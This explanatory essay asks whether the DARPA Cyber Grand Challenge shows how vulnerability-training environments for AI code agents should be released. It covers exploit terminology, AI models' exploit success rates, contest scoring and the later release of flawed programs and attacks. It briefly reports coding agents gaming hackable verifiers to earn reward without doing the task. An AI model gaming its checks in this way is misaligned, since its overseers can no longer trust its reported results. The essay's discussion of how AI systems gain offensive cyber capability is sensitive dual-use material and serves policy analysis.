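# Does the DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge show how executable vulnerability environments for code agents should be released?

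## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Universities and companies now build packaged copies of flawed software in which an AI system can practise finding, exploiting and repairing security flaws. Some of these packages measure what a model can do, and others train it. Suppose an author has just finished one, and an agent that practises in it for long enough gets better at exploiting real software. The author has to decide what to release and to whom. They could post everything online, give the package only to vetted applicants, or publish the results and withhold the software.

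The Cyber Grand Challenge is a possible precedent. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the contest in Las Vegas in August 2016, and seven computer systems attacked and repaired software with no human help. DARPA, too, needed flawed programs for machines to attack, and had to decide who could take part and what the public would see. Whether its choices answer the question for an author today depends on what the contest kept closed and how closely its software resembled the software in current environments. Judging either requires some vocabulary from computer security.

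### From flaw to patch

Suppose a public library has a small program for booking study rooms. Anyone with a library card can use it to book a room. It also stores borrowers' home addresses, which only staff may open. The programmer forgot to handle bookings that end before they begin.

For years nobody enters a booking that ends before it starts. Then a borrower mistypes and asks for a room from three o'clock to two o'clock, and the program crashes. That booking is a trigger, an input that reaches the mistake in the program and exposes it. The harm so far is small, since someone at the desk restarts the program and no address has leaked.

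A more patient visitor now works out a second, stranger booking. This time the program keeps running, treats the visitor as staff and prints the addresses. The programmer's mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make the software do what its owner did not permit. The second booking is an exploit, an input or program that uses a vulnerability to breach security. When the library learns of the problem, the supplier writes a patch, a change that removes the vulnerability or stops anyone from using it. Here the patch needs only one line, which rejects any booking that ends before it starts.

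Usage varies outside the example. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, also counts bad configuration among the causes of vulnerabilities, and it uses "exploit" even for software that only demonstrates that a flaw exists. People who test AI agents mostly distinguish demonstrating a flaw from using it to breach a system, and the difference matters a good deal for the release question. They call the demonstration a proof of vulnerability (PoV), or often a proof of concept. It is evidence that a flaw is real, and a referee can check it. Referees differ in how much it must show, but many accept a crash if it comes from the flaw in question. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that such a proof establishes only that someone can reproduce or reach the bug, and leaves open whether an attacker could do harm with it.

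*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could turn a PoV into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. It gave agents a PoV for each of 898 known vulnerabilities in real software and two hours per task. The best agent, which used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded on 157. Some failures may not reflect a lack of skill, since some flaws may be impossible to exploit this way and each agent had only one attempt per task.

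The gap between triggering a flaw and exploiting it is shrinking, though. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made several hundred attempts to exploit flaws already found in Firefox. Two succeeded, and the test cost about $4,000. A month later Anthropic reported repeating the test with Claude Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times. The argument that an environment is harmless because it only teaches agents to trigger flaws therefore relies on a gap that largely closed within weeks for one company's models.

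A mitigation is a general defence that makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. For example, the library's program might store its data in a different part of the computer's memory each time it starts, so that an attacker cannot predict where the data will be. Wang and colleagues ran their main test with such mitigations off. When they turned them on and repeated the successful tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's exploits fell from 157 to 45. A score from an environment therefore means little unless we know which mitigations were on.

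A patch protects only the copies it is applied to. CERT/CC distinguishes a product from its instances; the supplier may have fixed the booking program while two hundred other libraries still run old copies. A known (N-day) vulnerability is a flaw that has already been disclosed and usually patched, though unpatched copies may still be in use. The patch also helps attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the program before and after the change. In the library's case, the patch adds a line about backwards bookings, which makes the flaw easy to identify.

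In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 security patches for Firefox's script engine, the part of the browser that runs the code in web pages. The model produced crashes for 14 of the patched flaws and exploits for 8, the first in just under an hour. Fixes reached users a median of 19 days after appearing in Firefox's public source code. The test ran the engine outside the full browser, and a real attacker would also have to find and reach victims. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reported that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each.

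Environments like that of Wang and colleagues consist of N-day vulnerabilities, all of which have patches. The patches lower the risk of releasing such an environment, but how much depends on how many unpatched copies of the software are still running.

### Why a test can also train

A code agent is a language model that works on software by running commands, reading the results and continuing over many steps. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, define an environment by the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task adds an instruction and a grader. In an executable vulnerability environment, the surroundings are a packaged, resettable copy of vulnerable software, with tools and an automatic check, for testing or training agents. Resetting matters because attacks can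 break the software, and every attempt should start from the same state.

The verifier is the automatic check that decides whether the agent succeeded. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) treats it as one of an environment's four components, along with the instruction, the workspace in which the agent runs, and a list of the outputs that pass from the workspace to the verifier. The paper defines a verifier as hackable if an agent can earn the reward without doing what the instruction asks.

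Security contests had a simple verifier long before language models. In a capture-the-flag contest, the organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in deliberately vulnerable software, and contestants submit it to show that they broke in. The hacker convention DEF CON held the first widely recognised capture-the-flag contest in 1996. Some contests set stand-alone puzzles, while in others each team defends its own copy of the software and attacks everyone else's. In 2016 DARPA ran a version of the second kind in which machines competed. *AgentLSD* (2026) credits these contests with an objective success condition but calls them an imperfect model of real security work, because their authors construct puzzles instead of drawing on systems in actual use. Wang and colleagues adapted the flag to real software by placing a fresh secret where only unauthorised code could read it.

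In a test, someone counts the verifier's verdicts and publishes the total. Reinforcement learning uses the verdicts to train the model. The agent attempts a task many times, the verifier scores each attempt, and a training program adjusts the model to make what it did in the successful attempts more likely. Barber and Denain mention a common family of methods that compares attempts at the same task. In the simplest form, if one attempt in sixteen succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average score is 1/16. The success is 15/16 above the average and each failure is 1/16 below it, so the training program pushes the model towards the successful attempt and slightly away from the rest. If all sixteen fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing.

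Engineers at the Chinese company Xiaomi have trained a model on security flaws in this way. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how they gave the model a software project and a known flaw, and rewarded it for an input that triggered that flaw and no other. *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, tests agents on much the same task. The Xiaomi engineers used the same kind of task but wrote their own check, because they judged CyberGym's too error-prone to serve as a reward.

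A benchmark can also be used to train models, though it sometimes suits this poorly. People Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a model to succeed in at least 2 or 3 per cent of its attempts at a task before training it on that task. In the test by Wang and colleagues, GLM-5.1, one of the weaker models, solved 4 of the 898 tasks, and it would probably learn little from the rest at first.

Faults in the verifier are a further difficulty, and how much they matter depends on what the trainer wants. In that test, agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags. Wang and colleagues used AI judges, and human reviewers where the judges disagreed, to establish that only 120 came through the intended vulnerability. The other 90 are errors in a measurement, but they are still successes for a trainer who simply wants an agent that breaks into software.

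Other shortcuts are useless to everyone, because the agent earns its reward without learning any skill. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) reports 20 experiments on ordinary software-engineering tasks in which repairing the environments during training cut the rate of such cheating from 36.9 per cent to 0.06 per cent. One company founder told Barber and Denain that guarding against it takes "many many iterations". A sound verifier therefore takes a lot of work to build, and releasing one saves anyone who wants to train an agent much of that work.

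Trainers can also have a model imitate successful attempts instead of learning by trial and error. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) presents an environment for this. It contains 658 capture-the-flag challenges, and training on 486 successful attempts at them raised agents' scores by up to 11.6 percentage points, according to the summary in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026). The 2026 paper objects that attempts were accepted for training solely because the agent obtained the flag, without anyone examining how it did so. Imitation requires solutions to copy, but reinforcement learning requires only a verdict on each attempt, so leaving the solutions out of a release makes training slower, perhaps much slower, without preventing it.

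### Dual use

Dual-use means useful for both defence and attack. Suppose an agent has produced a working exploit for the library's booking program. The supplier can use it to prove that a backwards booking exposes addresses, when everyone had thought it only stopped the program, and can then fix that flaw before less serious ones. A thief can run the same exploit against a library that has not installed the patch. Wang and colleagues similarly say that defenders learn which flaws are severe, while attackers get cheaper exploits and can go after more targets.

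The overlap extends to whole systems. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an automated pipeline that finds flaws, assesses whether an attacker could exploit them and writes patches. One run cost $1.2 million and produced patches for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system. The same pipeline without the patch-writing stage would be well suited to an attacker.

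Environments are also dual-use. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 25 software systems for tasks of detecting, exploiting and patching flaws. Someone could release only the patching tasks and call the release defensive, but it would still include the vulnerable software, which is a large part of what an exploitation task requires. Calling a release dual-use means only that attackers and defenders both gain something from it, and leaves open which side gains more.

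### Three things an organiser can close

People who call a contest or benchmark "closed" may mean any of three things. Closed participation means only admitted people or systems may take part. A closed network means the software runs on machines cut off from the internet. Closed publication means the organisers withhold some or all of the material afterwards.

These vary independently. An organiser can invite seven teams, run the event on an isolated network and then post every program and exploit publicly. An online capture-the-flag contest can let anyone enter and never publish its solutions.

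Each closure also guards against something different. Isolation protects bystanders by limiting what an agent can reach if it attacks the wrong machine. It also protects the test. Xiao and colleagues gave their agents no internet access, and *MiMo-V2.6* cut off the network in its coding tasks so that the model could not look up published fixes. Neither purpose has to do with secrecy. Isolation lasts only while the organiser controls the machines. Anyone who downloads an environment decides what to connect it to, and its author can do little more than give advice.

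Limits on participation also lapse once the material is public, and people can then use it in ways nobody had in mind at the time of the event. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* uses 658 challenges from publicly available contest material. An automatic pipeline turned each one into a working environment in half a second on average, where an expert might have needed up to an hour.

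## How the Cyber Grand Challenge was run and scored

DARPA announced the Cyber Grand Challenge in October 2013, almost three years before the final. In the announcement (DARPA, 2013), programme manager Mike Walker said that patching a newly discovered flaw took days and hoped that machines could do it in seconds. He credited DARPA's earlier driverless-vehicle races with starting the development of self-driving cars, and wanted a contest to do the same for security. Each team would build a cyber reasoning system, DARPA's name for a program that finds, proves and repairs vulnerabilities without human help. The systems would play capture the flag against one another.

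DARPA paid some teams to develop a system after judging their written proposals, and the rest paid for themselves. By June 2014, when DARPA (2014) released the contest's software platform, 35 teams had registered. Registration stayed open until November. According to a talk at ISSISP (2017), a security summer school, 104 teams started the contest.

Most of them had left by the qualifying event on 3 June 2015. LegitBS, the group that then ran DEF CON's own capture-the-flag contest, counted 28 participants. Each received 131 unfamiliar programs and had 24 hours to return repaired versions and proofs that the originals were flawed. The security company Trail of Bits reported in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) that its system had found vulnerabilities in 65 programs and patched 94. It still finished ninth because its repaired programs ran too slowly, and only seven teams advanced.

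The final took place on 4 August 2016, alongside DEF CON. The official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, records 96 rounds between 16:00:45 UTC and 01:13:17 the next day, or about nine hours and thirteen minutes. DARPA's own web pages give less precise durations: more than eight hours in the results announcement (DARPA, 2016) and nearly twelve in a later summary, DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

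DARPA checked the scores overnight but did not confirm third place until 7 August. The totals below come from fuzyll (2016), a security blogger who worked through the score files after the event.

| Place | System | Team | Total score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | $2 million |
| 2 | Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | $1 million |
| 3 | Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | $750,000 |
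| 4 | Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 | none |
| 5 | Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | none |
| 6 | Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | none |
| 7 | Crspy | disekt | 236,248 | none |

The scores were close, with Crspy earning 87 per cent of Mayhem's winning total. A flawless system would have scored 568,800 by fuzyll's calculation, more than twice what Mayhem earned. DEF CON's organisers invited Mayhem to play in the human contest that followed, and Walker said that any result except last place would be shocking.

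### Who could enter

DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) required an entrant to be a US citizen, a permanent resident or a private organisation incorporated and mainly based in the United States. Team members could be of any nationality, as long as none was on a US sanctions list. CodeJitsu, one of the finalists, had members in Berkeley, Syracuse and Lausanne. When a foreign national asked whether they could set up a US company to serve as the entrant, DARPA said yes in its *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016). Government bodies could not enter, and neither could anyone whom DARPA paid to build the contest.

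The nationality rule probably comes from the US law that authorised the prizes. That law allows only citizens, permanent residents and US organisations to receive them, and DARPA made the entrant the recipient. Neither the rules nor the FAQ gives a security reason for the rule.

The qualifying event then narrowed the field on merit. To reach the final, a team needed one of the top scores, an acceptable paper describing its system, and a successful demonstration for visitors from DARPA. The final had seven places, but the rules referred only to "some teams" and gave no reason for that number.

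DARPA was much more explicit about fairness between the teams. Teams could not share members, technology unique to them, or financial interests. Anyone could ask the organisers a question, but DARPA published every answer to all competitors at the same time so that no team knew more than another. The qualifying event ran over the internet and was open to many participants, which gave teams a chance to cheat. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), an account by four people who worked on the scoring, describes the worry that one team might register many fake teams and use them to submit attacks that only it knew how to block.

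All these limits applied to places and prizes, and outsiders could still get the practice material. Anyone could download the platform from June 2014 onwards, and DARPA promised to release the source code of the new programs in each practice event before the next one began. DARPA kept the programs for the final secret until the contest, because teams that had seen them could have prepared by hand. Participation was closed in a fairly mild way, since someone who wanted to learn how to build an automated attacker in 2015 could get almost all the software without competing, and missed only the chance of a prize and some feedback on their scores.

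### An isolated network and no human help

The systems competed on what the rules call a "closed, monitored network". For the final, DARPA created an air gap, so the contest's machines had no connection of any kind to outside networks. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge CFE Event Plan* (2016) has a section on the air gap. According to DARPA's event log (2016), staff unplugged each system's cables the day before the final, and a DARPA deputy director cut a cable. Staff later carried in discs from four of the teams so that software could be reinstalled. The next morning they plugged the systems back into the contest network.

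DARPA explained these precautions mainly as a way to prove that the contest was honest. The organisers kept the cables exposed so that the audience could see that nobody was feeding the machines hidden instructions. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, describes eight referees monitoring 15 air-gapped supercomputers. The rules and the FAQ do not mention protecting outside computers as a reason for the precautions.

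The ban on human help meant that nobody could find a flaw by hand and pass it to the machine, but DARPA also had to decide what people could do if a server crashed during the qualifying event. A team member could restart a server, or even fix a bug in the team's own system, provided that nobody had learned anything by studying the target programs. Anyone who had studied them could no longer change the system.

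DARPA considered a more lenient rule for the final. In September 2015 it asked for comments on several options, including one that would have let a team stop and debug its system if it gave up all further points on the programs already in play. In May 2016 it decided that every round would run without people. Its stated aim was to show machines fixing new flaws within seconds, and pauses for debugging would have undermined that aim. Mayhem's team therefore could not step in when its system took too long to receive data and, as fuzyll reports, did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds.

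DARPA also guarded against rigged random numbers. The contest used them, for example, to decide when to test each program, so an organiser who could choose them could favour a team. DARPA therefore asked each finalist for a phrase, added one of its own, and used a published calculation to combine all eight into a seed that determined every random number in the contest. It had committed to its own phrase a week before the teams' phrases were due, in a form that let others check afterwards that the phrase had not changed. But it kept its methods for detecting human interference secret, because it thought that cheats who knew the methods could evade them.

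### Programs written for the contest

The systems attacked only new software. DARPA hired several groups of authors to write small network services, such as a simple mail server, and to put at least one vulnerability into each. Organisers called each service a challenge set, because some consisted of several programs working together. The final used 82 challenge sets.

The contest's programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA made for the contest by modifying Linux. Programs use system calls to request operations from the operating system, such as opening a file. Linux has hundreds of these calls. LegitBS's *What is DECREE?* (2016) notes that DECREE has far fewer, along with its own file format for programs. DARPA's draft list contained seven, which let a program stop, allocate memory, free it, wait for data, receive it, send it, and get random numbers. A program could not open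 a file, start another program or contact another machine.

An exploit for such a program is of little direct use to a criminal. An exploit for the contest's mail server, for example, consists of messages in a format invented for that one program, and it targets a mistake in code that nobody uses to handle real mail. A real mail server could not interpret the messages. Even an attacker who gained full control of the contest program would gain little, because they would find no files to open and no neighbouring machine to move on to. The library's booking program in the earlier example is different, since two hundred other libraries run it and hold real addresses.

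A system that had learned to find flaws in DECREE needed adapting to work on normal software, but its designers did not have to start again. DECREE ran on ordinary Intel processors, which DARPA chose so that more people could take part. The flaws were memory-handling mistakes of types that a public catalogue of software weaknesses lists because they turn up in real programs. Trail of Bits had built its system from components that already worked on Linux programs, and after failing to qualify, the company planned to use it on real software. The contest's design therefore kept individual exploits harmless but did much less to prevent the systems that produced them from being used outside the contest.

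The main reason DARPA gave for inventing both the software and the platform was measurement. With familiar software, a team could have loaded its system with human knowledge of old bugs and known formats. Walker told InformationWeek's *DARPA Cyber Defense Challenge* that he did not want the measurement "polluted" in this way. The FAQ likewise says that a system facing unknown programs has to work everything out for itself. DARPA also cited safety when it released DECREE, saying that the platform was incompatible with all other software and was meant to provide a safe environment for research. It did not specify the danger, though the remark makes most sense if it was thinking of exploits that leave the laboratory.

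The organisers had the target programs written to order, but they did not fully control which flaws the programs contained. Michael Thompson of the Naval Postgraduate School, who helped to design the scoring, analysed every successful exploit from the contest in *Reverse Engineering in Reverse*. He found that half of them did not work as the programs' authors had intended, because the authors had made accidental mistakes as well as deliberate ones and the machines had found those too.

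### What the referee did

Each of the seven systems managed its own server, and all the servers ran the same programs. DARPA's audience brochure, *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, describes a central referee, software that distributed new programs, tested whether the old ones still worked, passed attacks between systems and added up the scores.

Each round lasted at least four minutes and was followed by a break of at least thirty seconds. Rounds in the final averaged just under six minutes, including breaks. Most rounds had 15 challenge sets in play, and the referee introduced new ones and retired old ones during the day. In each round, the referee sent every server thousands of legitimate requests, called polls. A system could not protect a mail server, for example, by making it refuse all mail, because the referee would detect the unanswered polls.

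Attacks also passed through the referee, which mixed them in with the polls and concealed who had sent them, so a defender could not just block its rivals' traffic and had to judge each message by its contents. DARPA limited each system to ten attempts per round against each program on each server.

An attack counted if it proved a vulnerability. In the qualifying event, a crash was enough if it was of a kind caused by memory errors with security consequences. The final was stricter and accepted two forms of proof. A system could make the target crash in a controlled way, at values the referee had assigned beforehand, which stood in for taking over a computer. Or it could read a few bytes from a protected area of memory that the referee had filled with random data, which stood in for stealing a secret. Neither was likely to succeed by luck, although Price and colleagues report that one system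 kept guessing the secret bytes and was right once.

In the 2016 final, "proving" a vulnerability required much more than a plain crash, but less than Wang and colleagues require of today's AI agents, since a system could score without running any code of its own on the target.

A system that repaired a program had to send the new version to the referee. During the next round, all six opponents could download that version and look for weaknesses in it, and it went into service in the round after that. DARPA called this consensus evaluation and justified it with Shannon's maxim, the principle that a defence should hold even against an enemy who knows how it works. The organisers also hoped that rivals would catch mistakes introduced by hasty patches.

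That hope was not fulfilled in the final, where Price and colleagues found no case of a system exploiting such a mistake. The rule also let rivals copy a good patch and use it as their own, so several teams hid back doors in their repaired programs to attack anyone who did, but no rival was caught this way. One team added a decoy, a flaw that looked easy to exploit but that no attack could reach on the contest's hardware, and several opponents wasted attempts on it.

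DARPA had to run hostile software from seven teams on its own machines, with millions of dollars at stake. Thompson and Vidas (2018) built a system to vet the competitors' submissions, partly to catch attempts to subvert the contest, including attacks on the referee.

### The scoring formula

For each challenge set in each round, a system's score was

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

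and its final total was the sum over all challenge sets and rounds. Price and colleagues define the three factors as follows, and the FAQ agrees with them.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still did its job. The referee scored how many polls the program answered correctly and how much slower or bigger it had become, then used the lower score. A repaired program could use up to 5 per cent more time or memory than the reference version without penalty. Beyond that the score fell steeply, and a program that took twice as long would have scored zero.

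The security score was 2 if no opponent proved a vulnerability in the program during that round, and 1 if at least one did.

The Evaluation factor ranged from 1 to 2 and rewarded successful attacks. Each of the seven finalists had six opponents, so a system's factor was 1 plus one-sixth for each opponent it successfully attacked.

Suppose a system patches the mail server in a way that slows it slightly, giving it an availability of 0.9. Nobody breaks into its copy during the round, so security is 2. It proves the vulnerability against three of its six opponents, so evaluation is 1 + 3/6 = 1.5. The score is 0.9 × 2 × 1.5 × 100 = 270. If one opponent had broken in, security would have been 1 and the score 135. If the system had switched its copy off to keep attackers out, availability would have been 0, and so would the score. The maximum score for a program was 400, which required perfect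 availability, no successful attacks on the system's copy, and proof of the vulnerability against all six opponents.

Price and colleagues multiplied the factors because they considered all parts of the task equally important and did not want a team to win by excelling at one. But the factors had different ranges, so the parts did not count quite equally. A system that never attacked anyone lost at most half of its possible score, and so did one whose program was successfully attacked in every round. A system whose program stopped working lost everything. In effect, a team needed a working service to score at all, and defence and attack were bonuses of the same size.

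The contest also scored offence differently at its two stages. In the qualifying event, a system that only attacked scored 0, because it could earn points for a program only by blocking at least one of the attacks written by that program's authors. DARPA's rules presented the contest as one of defence, but in the final a system could earn the full 400 points without patching any program, if it broke into all six rivals and nobody broke into its own copies.

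### When it paid to patch

When a system patched a program, the service was down for the round in which opponents inspected the repaired version, and the system scored 0 for it that round. Price and colleagues say that this was deliberate, because real companies can rarely tolerate taking a service offline.

A well-designed system should have patched when the later gain outweighed the round it lost. Suppose a system has no successful attacks of its own, and opponents break into its copy of the mail server every round. If it does nothing, it earns 100 points a round. If it patches, it earns 0 for one round and then up to 200 a round. At the full 200, the totals are equal after two rounds, and patching is ahead from the third. If the patched program has an availability of only 0.5, the system earns 100 a round and never makes up for the round it lost.

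If nobody attacked a challenge set, the unpatched version earned 200 points a round, and a patch could only lose points. By fuzyll's count of the programs in each round, a challenge set stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average. Over that time, without attacks, it would have earned 3,400 points unpatched, 3,200 with a perfect patch, and 2,880 with a patch at 0.9 availability.

So the best time to patch depended on how often attacks succeeded, which no team could know beforehand. Successful attacks were rare. Competitors proved vulnerabilities in only 20 of the 82 challenge sets, and Price and colleagues conclude that teams would have scored higher by waiting for a successful attack before patching. One team they describe did roughly that. Another replaced all but three of its programs, apparently without regard to whether anyone had attacked them, and lost points for the downtime each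 time. It also sometimes restored the original program because an unrelated program was using so much of the server's processor that a good patch looked slow.

fuzyll drew a more embarrassing conclusion from the same data. An imaginary system that did nothing all day would have scored 258,500 points and come third, ahead of Mechanical Phish. Mayhem came close to being an example of this. From round 71 to round 94, counting from zero, its score in every round was exactly what the idle system would have earned, and the lead it had built up earlier was still enough to win.

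The estimate of the idle system's score assumes that every attack that worked on at least one competitor would have worked on the idle system, and that no others would have. Some attacks may have failed against every real competitor only because all of them had already patched, and these would have lowered the idle system's score. The idle system also couldn't really have won $750,000, as fuzyll jokes, because it would have scored 0 in the qualifying event. Still, by this estimate it would have outscored five of the seven finalists, and only Mayhem and Xandra gained more points from their efforts than they lost.

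Much of this follows from the organisers' decision to rely on competitors to attack each other in the final. In the qualifying event, they had tested every repaired program with attacks supplied by the program's author, so a team lost points if it failed to fix a known flaw. Price and colleagues explain that these attacks were unlikely to work on programs that kept changing, but concede that using them again might have given teams more reason to defend and shown their patching better. fuzyll similarly asked how one can test whether a machine repairs flaws without scoring it on known ones, but thought the game was well designed and blamed the result on the difficulty of the task.

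Another, smaller problem with the formula was that it failed to prevent general mitigations, which wrap a whole program in extra checks. The organisers had a low opinion of these and wanted patches that corrected the specific mistake. The penalty for extra time and memory was meant to discourage general mitigations, but the contest's programs were so small that even a modest patch could seem to add a lot of both. The organisers therefore padded the programs with a useless document and some pointless calculation. Teams discovered the padding, removed it and used the time and memory they saved for general mitigations. Price and colleagues accept that performance limits alone cannot enforce targeted patches on small programs.

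### Complaints about the documentation

fuzyll had trouble finding out how the final was scored at all. The broadcast of the event showed two formulas that contradicted each other. The rules did not contain the formula, and fuzyll did not see it in the FAQ either, and eventually found it in a small graphic in the brochure, without an explanation of how to calculate the factors.

fuzyll was mistaken about the FAQ. After inviting comments on a draft of the scoring method, DARPA published the final version there on 10 March 2014, with the range of every factor, and kept to it through the final. That entry does not include the multiplication by 100, which DARPA confirmed in another entry less than two weeks before the contest. A reader could understandably have missed the March entry, because the FAQ grew to 186 entries and, eight months later, DARPA still said in its November 2014 rules that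 the method for the final would follow once the finalists were known.

A more serious complaint is that DARPA published how it would calculate availability but withheld the code that measured time and memory, because it feared that competitors would reverse-engineer it and find ways to fool it. Trail of Bits had to build its own measurement tools for the qualifying event. They measured a typical slowdown of 33 per cent for its worst method of patching, while DARPA's official figure for its entry was 76 per cent. For memory, its own figure was 69 per cent and DARPA's was 28 per cent. The company had therefore worked to save memory at the expense of speed, which was the wrong trade. It calculated that it had scored 106 points, enough for second place, but its official score was 21.36.

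Trail of Bits took part of the blame, because its patching was not fully working until after the second of two practice events where teams could try out the official measurements. The organisers came to see that they were also at fault. Price and colleagues write that the secrecy left "too much ambiguity" and led some competitors to model the measurements wrongly. They argue that a penalty for slow programs can only produce faster ones if competitors understand what is being measured.

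## What was published after the Cyber Grand Challenge and what was kept back

After the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA published most of what it controlled, including the flawed programs and working attacks on them. The main things that stayed private were competing systems, which belonged to the teams. The contest itself had been more closed, with only seven finalists, an isolated network and secret measuring code.

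| Item | Who released or kept it | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, FAQ and scoring documents | DARPA | November 2013 onwards | released during the contest |
| DECREE and sample programs | DARPA | June 2014 onwards | released |
| Qualifying programs, with source code, proofs and patches | DARPA | complete by May 2016 | released after the event |
| Programs from the final, with the same extras | DARPA | by 2017 | released after the event |
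| Event data from the final | DARPA | announced August 2016, online by February 2017 | released, perhaps late |
| The final's operating-system kernel and measuring code | DARPA | still missing in April 2017 | withheld for at least eight months |
| Finalists' technical papers for DARPA | DARPA | no release planned | kept within the government |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | August 2016 | released, with known faults |
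| Galactica | CodeJitsu | undated | some components released |
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | Pentagon contract over a year after the final | sold |
| Xandra, Rubeus, Jima and Crspy | their teams | unknown | not in the official archive |

### Programs, attacks and patches

In its rules of May 2014, more than two years before the final, DARPA (2014) told entrants that it would log everything their systems produced in the final, including repaired programs and network traffic, and release the logs into the public domain. It claimed no rights over the software of self-funded teams, so they kept their systems even though they gave up control of the output.

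During the contest, DARPA released results in stages to keep the competition fair. After the first practice event, it planned to name the seven best teams and publish every score next to a digital fingerprint of the submission that earned it, so that each team could find its own score without learning which rivals had earned the others. For the qualifying event, DARPA planned to publish far more: the programs and their source code, the attacks and patches from both the programs' authors and the competitors, and recordings of the network traffic.

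The scores were public by July 2015, but Trail of Bits was still waiting for the programs' source code, which it needed to find out why 38 of its 94 patches had damaged the programs they were meant to protect. By May 2016, LegitBS could direct readers to the complete set of qualifying-round programs on GitHub, along with some sample programs for the final.

The official collection, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, has 250 programs. The two events used 213 of them, and the rest are presumably practice programs. Each program comes with its source code, a ready-to-run version, proofs of the vulnerabilities its authors put there, and a large set of test requests. The collection also includes submissions from the qualifying event, but only from the top 13 of the 28 teams.

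The published archive contains most of what an executable vulnerability environment needs, as well as reference exploits. For example, a researcher can download the package for the contest's mail server and run the author's proof against the original program, where it succeeds. The researcher can then patch the program and run the proof again. If the proof now fails and the program still answers the test requests correctly, the patch has probably worked. A verifier makes the same kind of check. DARPA also published virtual machines, simulated computers that anyone can reset, to run the programs in. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that hosts the archive, offers the material freely for research or for running similar contests.

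Lunge Technology describes vulnerabilities found in the collection as having "no real world impact". But according to its *Overview of released samples*, one sample recreated MS08-067, a flaw that Microsoft had patched in Windows in 2008. An exploit for the recreated flaw would not work on Windows, but a system that could find it could find a mistake that professional programmers had really made.

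### The record of the final

Within days of the final, DARPA announced that it had released all the code the systems had produced that day, so that others could analyze it and learn from it. In April 2017, Dan Guido, the head of Trail of Bits, wrote on the security mailing list Dailydave that DARPA had still not released the raw data. Manouchehri (2017) replied that the data had been online for a few months and contained about 20,000 repaired programs. By then, fuzyll had used it to calculate the score of a hypothetical system that did nothing. Either DARPA published the data some months after announcing its release, or it told too few people where to find it.

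The data takes up 37 gigabytes unpacked and is detailed enough to include the temperature of the water that cooled the computers. More usefully, it contains every patch, proof of vulnerability and network filter (a rule for blocking suspicious traffic) that the seven systems put into play. Mayhem's attacks and patches are therefore public, although Mayhem itself is not, so researchers can study what it produced but can learn much less about how it did so.

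Stortz (2017), in *DARPA CGC Recap*, pointed out that DARPA had not released two important pieces, the kernel (the core of the operating system) used in the final and the code that measured scores. In a message that Manouchehri later quoted, Chris Eagle, who had helped to design the scoring, agreed that the measuring code was missing. Eagle thought this mattered less for anyone studying the attacks, since most of the successful attacks would run on the public virtual machines. Some depended on details of the final's processors, which a researcher would have to imitate.

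Before the event, DARPA declined in its FAQ to name an official kernel because it wanted to keep fixing security holes in it up to and during the final. It also kept the measuring code from competitors so that they could not game it. Neither reason applied once the contest ended. DARPA published the source code of an adapted Linux kernel, but that kernel may differ from the one used in the final. MIT Lincoln Laboratory now lists a virtual machine and the source code of various tools for the final, but doesn't specify whether the measuring code is among them. Without that code, outsiders can't recalculate the availability scores, and fuzyll had to take DARPA's figures on trust.

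### Mechanical Phish and Mayhem

The archive does not include the competing systems. DARPA had no right to publish those of the self-funded teams. For teams that it paid, including ForAllSecure, DARPA specified "government purpose rights" in its slides from November 2013. In US contracting, these rights let the government use software and share it with contractors for government work, but not release it to the public. DARPA also required every finalist to describe its system in a technical paper, but intended to show the papers only to the government and its own support contractors. Each team therefore mostly decided what the public learned about its system.

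Shellphish, a group that included several PhD students, released many parts of its system, Mechanical Phish, in August 2016, the month of the final. Help Net Security's *Open sourced* called the material "both incomplete and jumbled". Shellphish's own guide to the code, *The Mechanical Phish*, warned that the system had very little documentation and might not install "without extreme effort". The guide also listed bugs, including one that had disabled the system's ability to exploit challenge sets made of several programs. In the final, the system had found 40 crashes that it could have exploited but had scheduled work on exploits for only 15 of them.

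These faults made the release hard to use, but anyone who repaired them would probably have had a better attacker than the system that came third. Shellphish also released the offensive half, including Rex, which turns crashes into exploits. The team later described its work in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* and in *Mechanical Phish* (2018), an article in a security magazine.

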